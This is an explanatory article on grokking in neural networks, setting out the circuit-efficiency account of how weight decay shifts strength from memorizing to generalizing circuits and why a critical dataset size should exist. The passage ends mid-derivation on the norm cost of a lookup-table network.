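# Circuit efficiency and the competition between memorizing and generalizing solutions in neural networks

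## Two ways to fit the same training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's answers on a set of examples, the training data, closer to the correct ones. Researchers keep other examples back as test data, and a network generalizes if it answers those correctly too. Accuracy on the two sets normally rises more or less together. In grokking, the network memorizes the training data early and reaches perfect accuracy on it, but does badly on the test data for a long time. Its test accuracy then jumps, although it has received no new examples.

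In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that has memorized the training examples and one that follows the rule behind them. The argument is easiest to follow on a task small enough to write out in full.

### One run of grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect and gave it its name. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of simple operations such as modular addition or division. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and the task was to fill in the table's missing cells. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect before step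 1,000. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up, so anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize. The loss on the test equations (a measure of error, defined below) rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000.

Later work has often used addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 60 plus 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each has one correct answer out of 113, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

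Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of these pairs, which leaves about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing, according to *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026). Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%, and the same thing happened from five different random starting points. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment is the same as one training step because every update used all of the training pairs.) Varma and colleagues followed a single run on the same task more closely. By step 200 the network got every training pair right, but its test loss had gone up. The test loss began to fall at about step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalized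 well.

Whether generalization is delayed, and for how long, depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues found that the network generalized immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but still had not generalized after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules.

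The network learns addition late in the run, which is puzzling because it already answers every training example correctly from step 200 on. Training responds only to those examples, so one would expect the weights to settle at that point, or at most to fit the examples a little more tightly. The remaining cells of the table can be filled in 113 to the power 8,939 ways, all compatible with a perfect training score, and only one of them corresponds to addition.

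### Why the loss keeps falling after accuracy is perfect

Part of the puzzle goes away because training minimizes cross-entropy loss rather than the number of wrong answers. For each possible answer, the network produces a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, and the loss on the training set is the average over examples. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, but the loss also depends on how far ahead it is.

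Take a classifier with only two possible answers, and suppose it gives the correct one a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 1. Its answer is already right. Now double both logits, and double them again:

| Logits (correct, wrong) | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 4, 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 8, 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 16, 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The classifier gives the same answer in every row and its accuracy stays at 100%, but the loss drops by a factor of almost a thousand. With two answers, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where *m*, the margin, is the correct logit minus the wrong one. Doubling the logits doubles *m*, which lowers the loss only if the classifier is already right. If it had been wrong, with logits of 1 for the correct answer and 2 for the other, doubling them would have raised the loss from 1.31 to 2.13.

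Varma and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that on every training example the correct answer *y\** has a higher logit than any other answer. Then multiplying all the logits by any number *c* greater than 1 lowers the loss. The proof starts by writing the loss on one example as

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{y'\neq y^*} e^{\,o^{y'}-o^{y^*}}\Bigr)$$

where $o^{y}$ is the logit of answer *y*. Since the correct logit is the largest, every difference in the exponents is negative. Multiplying by *c* makes each difference more negative, so each exponential shrinks, and the sum and its logarithm shrink too. This holds for every example and therefore for the average. It does depend on perfect accuracy, because a misclassified example contributes at least one positive difference, and that term grows.

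A network can always lower its cross-entropy loss a bit further, so the common description of grokking as generalization after "zero loss" is mistaken, as Nanda and colleagues point out. The loss gets very small but never reaches zero, although a computer can round it to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this happens once the margin passes about 16.6, and the rounding has side effects of its own. There is also evidence that training does keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113, mostly without any pressure to keep the weights small. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up strongly with the direction that only increases the logits' scale.

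That explains why the weights keep changing after step 200. It does not explain grokking, because scaling up all the logits by the same factor makes a memorizing network more confident without changing its answers on the training or test pairs.

### The price of large logits

A network usually gets larger logits by having larger weights, and in most grokking experiments larger weights carry a cost. The parameter norm is the length of the vector of all the weights, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a pressure in training that shrinks the weights. In the simplest case it is the same as adding a penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes

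$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,P^2$$

where *P* is the parameter norm and the constant *α* sets how much the penalty counts. AdamW, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, applies the shrinkage directly instead, taking a small fixed proportion off every weight at each step.

Once a network has perfect training accuracy, larger weights reduce the cross-entropy but increase the weight penalty. The two effects balance at some point because the benefit of extra confidence shrinks quickly. At a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m), so each further unit of margin removes about 63% of the remaining loss, while the penalty keeps growing. With AdamW, the balance point also depends on ε. The algorithm divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, and adds this small constant to the estimate to avoid dividing by a number too close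 to zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) derives that after memorization the margin should stop growing at about log(1/ε), or 18.4 at the usual value of 10⁻⁸. In the paper's experiments on addition modulo 31, which used a version of the loss that avoids the rounding problem, margins levelled off near the predicted values with weight decay and climbed past them without it.

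Weight decay matters a good deal in practice. Power and colleagues compared a range of changes to the training procedure on one task, composing permutations of five objects, and found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes. But weight decay cannot be the full explanation, because their division run, which took a million steps, used none.

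### A table and a rule

A penalty on weights can favor one solution over another only if the network has at least two solutions available. Varma and colleagues describe these solutions as circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that map inputs to logits. Two circuits can be present in the same network at once and may share weights, and many different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

The memorizing circuit behaves like a lookup table. It returns the right answer for each of the 3,830 training pairs and has no entry for any other pair. Memorization is enough for perfect training accuracy whether or not there is a rule to find. On one of the operations that Power and colleagues tried, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its training data but never generalized within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of all pairs. The lookup table describes only the circuit's behavior,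 and nobody has worked out the mechanism. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the memorizing algorithm, but they note that it comes in at least two forms, one of which gives the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a). A network that memorized in that way would get an unseen pair right whenever the reversed pair was in the training data. With 30% of pairs used for training, this would happen for about 30% of unseen pairs, so test accuracy somewhat above chance does not prove that a network has found the rule.

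The generalizing circuit is much better understood, because Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it from the weights of a trained network. The network places each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number *k*, the frequency, says how many times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. Adding two numbers then means adding two rotations, and the wrap-around at 113 comes for free, since a full turn leads back to the start. The network does this for several frequencies at once, and apart from a weighting of the terms the logit for a candidate answer *c* is

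$$o^{c} = \sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

If *c* is the correct answer, every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6. A weighted sum of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. The loss rose markedly when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

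The details vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which transformers used between three and eight frequencies, simpler networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. These differences don't matter here because the circuit computes the answer from *a* and *b* by the same procedure for all 12,769 pairs, whether or not they were in the training data.

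Both the memorizing and generalizing circuits give perfect accuracy on the training pairs, and either can make the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily low if its weights are large enough. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that training finds a generalizing solution by chance as it moves randomly among solutions that fit equally well. Nanda and colleagues found this explanation insufficient on its own, because measurements inside the network show the generalizing circuit developing steadily for thousands of steps before test accuracy improves. Varma and colleagues propose that the generalizing circuit forms more slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it needs less parameter norm than the memorizing circuit to produce logits of the same size. Under weight decay, training can therefore still lower the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, and test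 accuracy rises as the balance shifts.

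## Theory: how weight decay divides strength between circuits

The main idea predates the theory of circuit efficiency. Liu and colleagues credit Rohin Shah with suggesting, in 2021, that generalizing solutions reach a lower loss than overfitting ones, so the training loss itself pushes the network toward them. Shah argued that a memorizing function is so complicated that training might raise the probability of the correct answer to only 0.95, compared with 0.99 for a simple rule, giving losses of about 0.05 and 0.01. He also supposed that the network drifts more or less randomly until it finds the rule. That part, like Beren Millidge's similar proposal, does not fit the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues measured.

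Quintin Pope gave a different reason in 2022. Gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps to lower the loss, strengthens a mechanism whenever it helps with a training example, and a general mechanism helps with more examples than a narrow one. Pope expected many shallow mechanisms to merge step by step into a few general ones, whereas Shah thought that grokking happens on tasks where nothing useful lies between the full lookup table and the full rule. Varma and colleagues, who include Shah, kept Shah's assumption. They write that an appendix to the paper by Nanda and colleagues already explains grokking by the simplicity of the generalizing solution, and they present their theory as a specific version of that explanation.

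Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, came closest to the later theory. (Double descent is a pattern in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again.) They describe a network as a collection of patterns, each of which gets a growing share of the training examples right. The share follows an S-shaped curve over time:

$$p_i(t)=\frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-s_i(t-b_i)}}$$

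where $\gamma_i$ is the largest share the pattern ever reaches, $s_i$ its speed and $b_i$ the time at which it is halfway there. The network answers a training example correctly if at least one pattern does. Each pattern also has a fixed generalization score between 0 and 1, which measures how well it does on unseen examples.

Suppose that a memorizing pattern with a score of 0 and a general pattern with a score of 1 both end up covering all of the training data. Test accuracy in the basic model is then the average of the two scores and stays at 50%. To get the full jump to 100%, Davies and colleagues declared the general pattern "preferred", so that only its score counts wherever it applies. The model therefore reproduces grokking only because they built in this preference. To explain the preference, they speculated that weight decay speeds up generalization by hindering memorization, but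 their experiments examined network size instead. They trained transformers of different sizes on division modulo 97 and found that generalization can lag behind memorization as the network gets larger, much as it does when training gets longer.

### Three ingredients

Varma and colleagues replace the unexplained preference with a difference in parameter norm. They argue that three conditions are together enough for grokking:

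1. The task has a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. Training builds the generalizing circuit more slowly, so the memorizing circuit is the stronger of the two early on.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, still presents grokking as this kind of competition.

Weight decay shrinks every weight in the same way, whichever circuit it belongs to, so it is not obvious why it should favor one circuit over another. Showing why, and by how much, takes some mathematics.

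### The cost of a stronger circuit

Varma and colleagues work this out in a model small enough to solve. The logits of the whole network are a weighted sum of the logits of its circuits:

$$o^{y}(x)=\sum_i w_i\,o_i^{y}(x)$$

Each circuit *i* has a non-negative strength $w_i$. In this model, training changes only these strengths.

A stronger circuit needs larger weights. How much larger depends on how the circuit is built, and the model takes its rule from a simple kind of network. Consider a network with κ layers and no constant terms, in which each unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying every weight by *c* contributes one factor of *c* at each layer, so the logits grow by a factor of $c^{\kappa}$. With three layers, doubling all the weights makes the logits eight times as large. To make the logits *w* times as large, it is therefore enough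 to make the weights $w^{1/\kappa}$ times as large. If *P* is the circuit's parameter norm at strength one, then its norm at strength *w* is

$$w^{1/\kappa}P$$

In the model, the scaling exponent κ can be any positive number, including a fraction. A circuit inside a transformer need not follow this power law, and the measurements discussed below do not fit it.

Varma and colleagues use the same set-up to define efficiency formally. They rescale the circuits so that all of them produce the same average logit at strength one, and call a circuit more efficient the smaller its *P* is. *P* does not change with the circuit's strength, whereas a more obvious measure, the size of the logits divided by the norm, does. If κ is 1.2, raising the strength from 1 to 8 multiplies the logits by 8 and the norm by about 5.7, so the same circuit would come out 41% more efficient by that measure.

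The last step is to add up the costs. As long as no weight belongs to two circuits, the squared norm of the network is simply the sum of the squared norms of its circuits, and the total loss becomes

$$L(w)=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i C_i\Bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i\bigl(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\bigr)^2$$

where $C_i$ stands for circuit *i* and α sets the strength of weight decay, as before. This is the effective loss, a function of the strengths alone.

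### Sharing or winner takes all

Varma and colleagues' Theorem D.4 gives the division of strength that minimizes the effective loss, assuming that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data. Under this assumption, the cross-entropy depends only on the total strength, so the best division of any given total is the one with the smallest weight penalty. Strength $w_i$ in circuit *i* contributes $w_i^{2/\kappa}P_i^2$ to this penalty, leaving out the constant α/2.

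As an example, two equally efficient circuits each have a *P* of 1, and their strengths add up to 8. If κ is 1, the weight decay penalty on each circuit is the square of its strength. The total penalty is 64 if one circuit has all the strength and 16 + 16 = 32 if each has a strength of 4, so sharing gives the lower penalty. If κ is 3, the penalty on each circuit is its strength to the power 2/3. The total is then 4 for one circuit at strength 8 and about 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.0 for two at strength 4, so putting all the strength into one circuit gives the lower penalty. The dividing line is κ = 2, where the penalty is proportional to the strength and every split between equally efficient circuits gives the same total.

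In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Varma explained the threshold by comparing how fast the penalty and the logits grow. The penalty grows as the square of the norm. If the logits grow faster than that, it is better to put all the strength into the more efficient circuit, and if they grow more slowly, it is better to divide it between the circuits. Filan likened this to investing under increasing and diminishing returns.

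For circuits that differ in efficiency, take first the case where κ is 2 or more. Suppose a less efficient circuit *j* has some strength, and move all of it to the most efficient circuit *i*. The total stays the same, so the cross-entropy does too. The penalty goes down, because $P_i$ is smaller than $P_j$ and because, for a power 2/κ of at most 1,

$$(w_i+w_j)^{2/\kappa}\le w_i^{2/\kappa}+w_j^{2/\kappa}$$

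Any division that leaves strength in a less efficient circuit can be improved in this way, so all such circuits have zero strength at the minimum.

If κ is below 2, the cost of a little extra strength in circuit *i* is proportional to $w_i^{2/\kappa-1}P_i^2$. The power in this expression is now positive. The first sliver of strength in any circuit is therefore almost free, and each further sliver costs more than the one before. It always saves something to move a sliver from a strong circuit to one that has none, which means that every circuit ends up with at least some strength, however inefficient it is. The savings stop once a little extra strength costs the same in every circuit, that is, once $w_i^{(2-\kappa)/\kappa}P_i^2$ has the same value for all of them. Solving for $w_i$ gives

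$$w_i\propto P_i^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

In their simulations, Varma and colleagues use a generalizing circuit with a *P* of 1, a memorizing circuit with a *P* of 2, and a κ of 1.2. The exponent is then −2.4/0.8 = −3, and since 2 to the power −3 is 1/8, the generalizing circuit is eight times as strong as the memorizing one. For a total strength of 9, this 8 to 1 split gives a weight decay penalty of 36. The penalty is 38.9 if the generalizing circuit has all the strength, 61.3 if the two circuits are equally strong, and 155.8 if the memorizing circuit has all the strength.

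The constant α does not appear in the formula for the strengths. Stronger weight decay lowers the total strength at the minimum, but in this model any positive amount gives the same 8 to 1 ratio. The ratio is very sensitive to κ, however. With the same two circuits, it is 4 to 1 at κ = 1, 64 to 1 at κ = 1.5 and about 262,000 to 1 at κ = 1.8, beyond which the result is practically winner takes all.

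Varma and colleagues state the theorem for any differentiable training loss with a lower bound, not only cross-entropy, and for penalties on powers of the weights other than the square. With a penalty on the *q*-th power, the threshold for κ is *q* instead of 2.

### Three simulations

The theorem identifies the best division of strength, but not the timing that characterizes grokking. To test whether the three ingredients also produce the delay, Varma and colleagues trained the two-circuit model by gradient descent. Both circuits are lookup tables with 113 possible answers. The generalizing table gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer on both training and test inputs. The memorizing table does the same on training inputs but gives a logit of 1 to a wrong answer on every test input. All other logits are 0. The two tables are therefore identical on the training data, as the theorem requires.

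To control how fast each circuit grows, the simulation represents its strength as the product of two factors, which gradient descent adjusts separately. Each factor's update is proportional to the other factor, so a circuit with a small factor starts slowly. The first factor starts at 0 for both circuits, which makes all the initial logits zero. The second starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and, in runs that include slow learning, at 0.005 for the generalizing one. Early growth in strength is proportional to the square of this second factor, so in those runs the generalizing circuit initially grows 40,000 times more slowly. In every run, κ is 1.2, α is 0.005 and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is 0.01.

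| Simulation | *P* (generalizing, memorizing) | Second factor at start (generalizing, memorizing) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Falls after a long delay |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Falls along with the training loss |

With all three ingredients in place, the familiar curves of grokking appear. The memorizing circuit grows first, and the generalizing circuit starts to grow noticeably only by about step 2,500. It then takes over from the memorizing circuit, and the total parameter norm falls. Minimizing the effective loss for these settings, once with each circuit alone and once with both, shows how much there is to gain:

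| Circuits in use | Total strength | Cross-entropy | Parameter norm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing only | 7.4 | 0.066 | 10.6 | 0.347 |
| Generalizing only | 8.7 | 0.018 | 6.1 | 0.110 |
| Both, 8 to 1 | 8.8 | 0.017 | 5.9 | 0.103 |

The network that has only memorized is already at the point where cross-entropy and the weight penalty balance. Adding the generalizing circuit can lower both parts of the loss. The cross-entropy falls by about three quarters and the norm by more than 40%, even though training accuracy was already perfect. Most of the gain comes from the generalizing circuit alone, since also keeping a little of the memorizing circuit lowers the total loss only from 0.110 to 0.103.

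Varma and colleagues report that the generalizing circuit never grows when it is less efficient than the memorizing one. This cannot be exactly true at the minimum, because with κ at 1.2 every circuit gets some strength, and a circuit with twice the norm of its rival should end up with an eighth of the rival's strength. This small strength would not improve test accuracy, though, because the memorizing table's wrong answer would still have by far the larger logit on every test input.

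When both circuits learn at the same speed, the generalizing circuit is at least as strong as the memorizing one throughout the run. The test loss stays close to the training loss, and generalization is not delayed. An efficiency advantage alone therefore leads to ordinary generalization, and the delay in the model comes entirely from the generalizing circuit's slow start. The simulation does not explain that slow start, because the small initial factor is one of its settings.

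### How far the model resembles a network

In the simulated model, the three ingredients are sufficient for grokking, and grokking disappears without the efficiency advantage or without the difference in speed. Varma and colleagues call the example a validation of the ingredients, not a quantitative prediction about real runs, and say that they chose many of its assumptions for simplicity.

The matching curves are not evidence about transformers, because the generalizing table contains the test answers from the start and the modelers chose its lower norm and slow growth. The curves would also be weak evidence for efficiency in particular, since the pattern model by Davies and colleagues produces a delayed jump in test accuracy without parameter norms or weight decay. Distinguishing the two accounts requires predictions that depend on each circuit's efficiency.

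The model also mispredicts how test accuracy rises during grokking. It treats all test inputs as alike, so accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% when the generalizing logit overtakes the memorizing one. In the interview with Filan, Varma pointed out that real networks pass through intermediate values because the generalizing circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others. He connected this with the account by Nanda and colleagues, who divide training into memorization, circuit formation and a final cleanup in which the network removes its memorizing components. Varma expects no change in test accuracy while the generalizing logits are still far below the memorizing ones. Even when the two are about level, the network will still get some test inputs wrong, and it will reach full accuracy only once the memorizing circuit is mostly gone. He added that the theory is mainly about the state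 in which training settles and explains much less about how the circuits interact along the way.

A more basic problem is that the model treats the circuits as separate. Each has its own parameter norm, and they interact only when their logits are added. Varma told Filan that this is "completely unrealistic", though he thought the predictions it led to were pretty good. In real networks, much of the parameter norm is in the same weights during memorization and after generalization, and the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. He suspects that both circuits use whichever weights happened to be large at the start of training.

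The effective loss adds up a separate penalty for each circuit, which is inaccurate when circuits share weights. Suppose one circuit needs a weight of 3 and another needs a weight of 4. If these are separate weights, they contribute 9 + 16 = 25 to the squared norm. If both requirements fall on the same weight and add up, the contribution is 49, and if they have opposite signs it is 1. The penalty for strengthening either circuit therefore depends on what the other is doing with the shared weights. Varma's guess is that when circuits compete for weights, something closer to one cannibalizing the other happens, with circuits changing shape instead of merely growing or shrinking.

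Assuming identical logits on the training data is also an idealization. A perfect lookup table gives every wrong answer the same score, but the circuit for modular addition gives some wrong answers much higher scores than others. In the five-frequency example above, the highest-scoring wrong answer got about half the score of the correct one. The cross-entropy then depends on how strength is divided between the circuits as well as on the total, so the 8-to-1 ratio would not follow exactly even if the power law held.

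Finally, a real network may be able to duplicate a circuit instead of scaling it up. Varma told Filan that duplication is more efficient under a squared penalty, if the network has room for the copy. In the model, this holds only when κ is below 2. At κ = 1.2, two copies at half strength incur a total penalty 37% smaller than the original at full strength, and eight copies at one eighth of the strength incur a quarter of the original penalty. With unlimited room, the penalty for any circuit would shrink toward zero, so a circuit's efficiency is well defined only for a network of limited size, where circuits compete for space as well as for parameter norm.

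## Theory: why there should be a critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues set the generalizing circuit's lower norm by hand in their simulations. They expect the same advantage in real networks because a memorizing circuit must store more as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit doesn't have to change if its rule already covers the new examples.

### What one more example costs

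Suppose someone trains two networks with weight decay, one on a set of examples and the other on the same set plus one new example. Varma and colleagues argue that the extra example cannot make the network more efficient. If it did, the network trained on the larger set would also have a lower total loss on the original examples, since it would reach about the same cross-entropy with a smaller weight penalty. Training on the original examples should then have already found that solution.

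The argument becomes exact as a constraint problem. Take the margin on an example to be the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and look for the smallest parameter norm that gives every example in a training set *S* a margin of at least 1:

$$N(S)=\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{margin}_\theta(x)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S$$

Here θ stands for all the weights. Each example adds a constraint, which can rule out settings of the weights but cannot allow new ones, so the minimum cannot fall. It stays the same if the best network for *S* already gives the new example a margin of 1 or more. Otherwise that network violates the new constraint, and the minimum rises unless another network of the same norm fits the larger set.

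The same reasoning applies to each kind of circuit separately. In the circuit for modular addition, the logit of a candidate answer depends only on how far the candidate is from the correct answer, so the margin is the same for all 12,769 pairs and the circuit needs no extra norm as the training set grows. A lookup table has to change for nearly every new pair. One exception is a memorizing circuit that treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike, which doesn't have to change for the second of two mirrored pairs. The argument also does not specify how fast the memorizing circuit's norm rises, and a very slow rise would be consistent with it.

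Actual training minimizes a loss plus a weight penalty, not the norm at a fixed margin. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, connect the two problems through an earlier theorem by Colin Wei and others. The theorem applies to networks in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales all the logits by a fixed power of that factor. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the best solution, relative to its norm, approaches the largest possible value. Maximizing the margin at a given norm is equivalent to minimizing the norm at a given margin. But the theorem describes the best solution, and gradient descent may settle on a worse one. Varma and colleagues claim only that, on average, efficiency does not improve as the dataset grows.

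### Where the costs cross

Write $P_M(D)$ for the norm that the memorizing circuit needs with *D* training examples, and $P_G$ for the norm of the generalizing circuit, both at the same logit size. For a tiny dataset, say fewer than five examples, Varma and colleagues expect memorization to be the cheaper option, because a handful of table entries should take less norm than the whole apparatus of circles and frequencies. As *D* grows, $P_M$ rises and $P_G$ stays where it is. The critical dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$ is the point at which they meet:

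$$P_M(D_{\text{crit}})=P_G$$

Varma and colleagues expect grokking well above the critical dataset size. Well below it, the memorizing circuit is more efficient, so generalizing has no advantage.

A task may have no critical dataset size, because the training set cannot be larger than the number of possible inputs. If a task has only 50 inputs and the circuit for its rule needs as much parameter norm as memorizing 60, then memorizing all 50 is still more efficient. This might be why Power and colleagues saw no generalization on x³ + xy² + y even when they trained on 95% of the possible input pairs, although they would have seen the same result if a generalizing circuit formed too slowly to appear within the training steps allowed.

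The threshold may also differ between runs. Varma and colleagues call it "an oversimplified concept", since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. Small differences between circuits could change the threshold considerably. If the memorizing circuit's squared norm is proportional to *D*, then $D_{\text{crit}}$ is proportional to $P_G^2$, so a generalizing circuit with 10% more norm has a threshold 21% higher.

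### How sharp the switch could be

The formula for dividing strength between circuits shows what happens on either side of the threshold, given some assumption about how fast memorization gets more expensive. The calculation here is an illustration and not a fit to any network. It assumes that the squared norm of the memorizing circuit grows in proportion to *D*, so that

$$\left(\frac{P_M(D)}{P_G}\right)^2=\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}$$

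For a scaling exponent κ below 2, the formula then gives this ratio of the generalizing circuit's strength to the memorizing circuit's:

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M}=\left(\frac{P_M(D)}{P_G}\right)^{\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}=\left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\frac{\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

With κ at 1.2, as in the simulations, the exponent is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. At κ = 1.9 it is 1.9/0.1 = 19.

| Dataset size relative to the threshold | Strength ratio at κ = 1.2 | Strength ratio at κ = 1.9 |
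|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.000002 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.15 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | about 520,000 |
| 4 | 8 | about 270 billion |

At κ = 1.2, the balance shifts gradually, and the generalizing circuit is only 2.8 times as strong as the memorizing circuit when the dataset is twice the critical size. At κ = 1.9, it is six times as strong when the dataset is just 10% larger than the critical size.

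A gradual shift in strength can still produce an abrupt change in accuracy. In the two-circuit model, test accuracy jumps when the ratio passes 1, whatever the value of κ, so a sharp transition in a real network would be weak evidence about the value of κ. The exponents also depend on the assumed growth rate. If the squared norm grew with the square root of *D*, every exponent would be half as large, and at κ = 1.2 the dataset would have to be four times the critical size for the ratio to reach 2.8.

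### Why the strength of weight decay should not matter

The weight decay constant α does not appear in the condition that defines the threshold. It multiplies the penalty on both circuits, so doubling it doubles both penalties and does not change which circuit has the smaller one. Varma and colleagues therefore predict the same critical dataset size for any positive amount of weight decay, though they expect the amount may affect how long a network takes to grok.

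This prediction depends on both circuits having the same κ. Weaker weight decay allows larger logits, and if one circuit's norm grows faster with its logits than the other's, the circuit that is cheaper at small logits may be the more expensive one at large logits. Suppose the exponents are $\kappa_G$ for the generalizing circuit and $\kappa_M$ for the memorizing one. At logit size *s*, their norms are equal when

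$$P_M(D)\,s^{1/\kappa_M}=P_G\,s^{1/\kappa_G}$$

If $P_M^2$ is again proportional to *D*, squaring both sides and solving for the dataset size gives

$$D_{\text{crit}}(s)\propto s^{\,2/\kappa_G-2/\kappa_M}$$

The power is zero only if the exponents are equal. If $\kappa_G$ is 1.2 and $\kappa_M$ is 1.5, the power is one third, so making the logits eight times as large would double the threshold.

Weight decay changes the logits by much less than that. In the two-circuit model with only the generalizing circuit present, cutting the weight decay α from 0.005 to 0.0005 raises the best logit size from 8.7 to 10.9, because the cross-entropy falls steeply as the margin grows. With the unequal exponents above, this would raise the threshold by about 8%. An experiment could easily miss a shift of this size, particularly if the threshold also varies from run to run. Finding no effect of weight decay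 would therefore fit the theory, but it would not show that the two circuits share a scaling exponent.

### What has been proved about low-norm solutions

So far the greater efficiency of the generalizing circuit is only an expectation. Morwani and colleagues prove it for modular addition in a network simpler than a transformer, with a single hidden layer and no constant terms. Each hidden unit, or neuron, adds a weight for *a* to a weight for *b*, squares the sum and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. The paper uses an unusual norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. Since the network's logits also grow with the cube of the weights, this norm lets the proof optimize one neuron at a time and then combine them freely.

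The theorem holds for any prime *p* above 2, a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a training set containing all p² pairs. In every such network that gets the largest possible margin for its norm, each active neuron's weights follow cosine waves of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron. This solution is much like the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, but for p = 113 it has 56 frequencies, compared with five in their transformer.

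For a given norm, a neuron contributes most to the margin on average when it uses a single frequency. Its average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes, one each from the weights for *a*, *b* and the answer. If the neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies without increasing its norm, each amplitude falls to about 71% of its former value and each product to about 35%. The two products add up to only about 71% of the single-frequency contribution.

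Morwani and colleagues also trained such networks on addition modulo 71. The margin approached the value the theorem gives, and nearly all neurons ended up with a single frequency. They repeated the experiment with a more common type of neuron and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a setup the theorem does not cover. In this second experiment, most neurons had about 90% of their power in one frequency.

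When the training data is the full table, there are no unseen pairs, so the theorem compares mechanisms and not test accuracies. It does not address partial training sets, but the paper also constructs a network that is useful for that case because it works as a pure lookup table. The network assigns two neurons to each stored pair, and their outputs cancel unless both inputs match. At a fixed margin, its squared norm grows in exact proportion to the number of stored pairs, as assumed in the illustration above.

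Morwani and colleagues include the lookup table only to show that a network can answer every pair correctly without using waves, and they do not calculate a critical dataset size. One can get a rough figure by comparing the costs. By the theorem, a network that gives all pairs a margin of 1 has a cubed norm of at least

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{27}{2}}\;\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)$$

which is about 4,370 for p = 113. With its weights scaled as economically as possible, the lookup network has a cubed norm of 3√3/2, or about 2.6, per stored pair. The costs are equal at

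$$D=\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)$$

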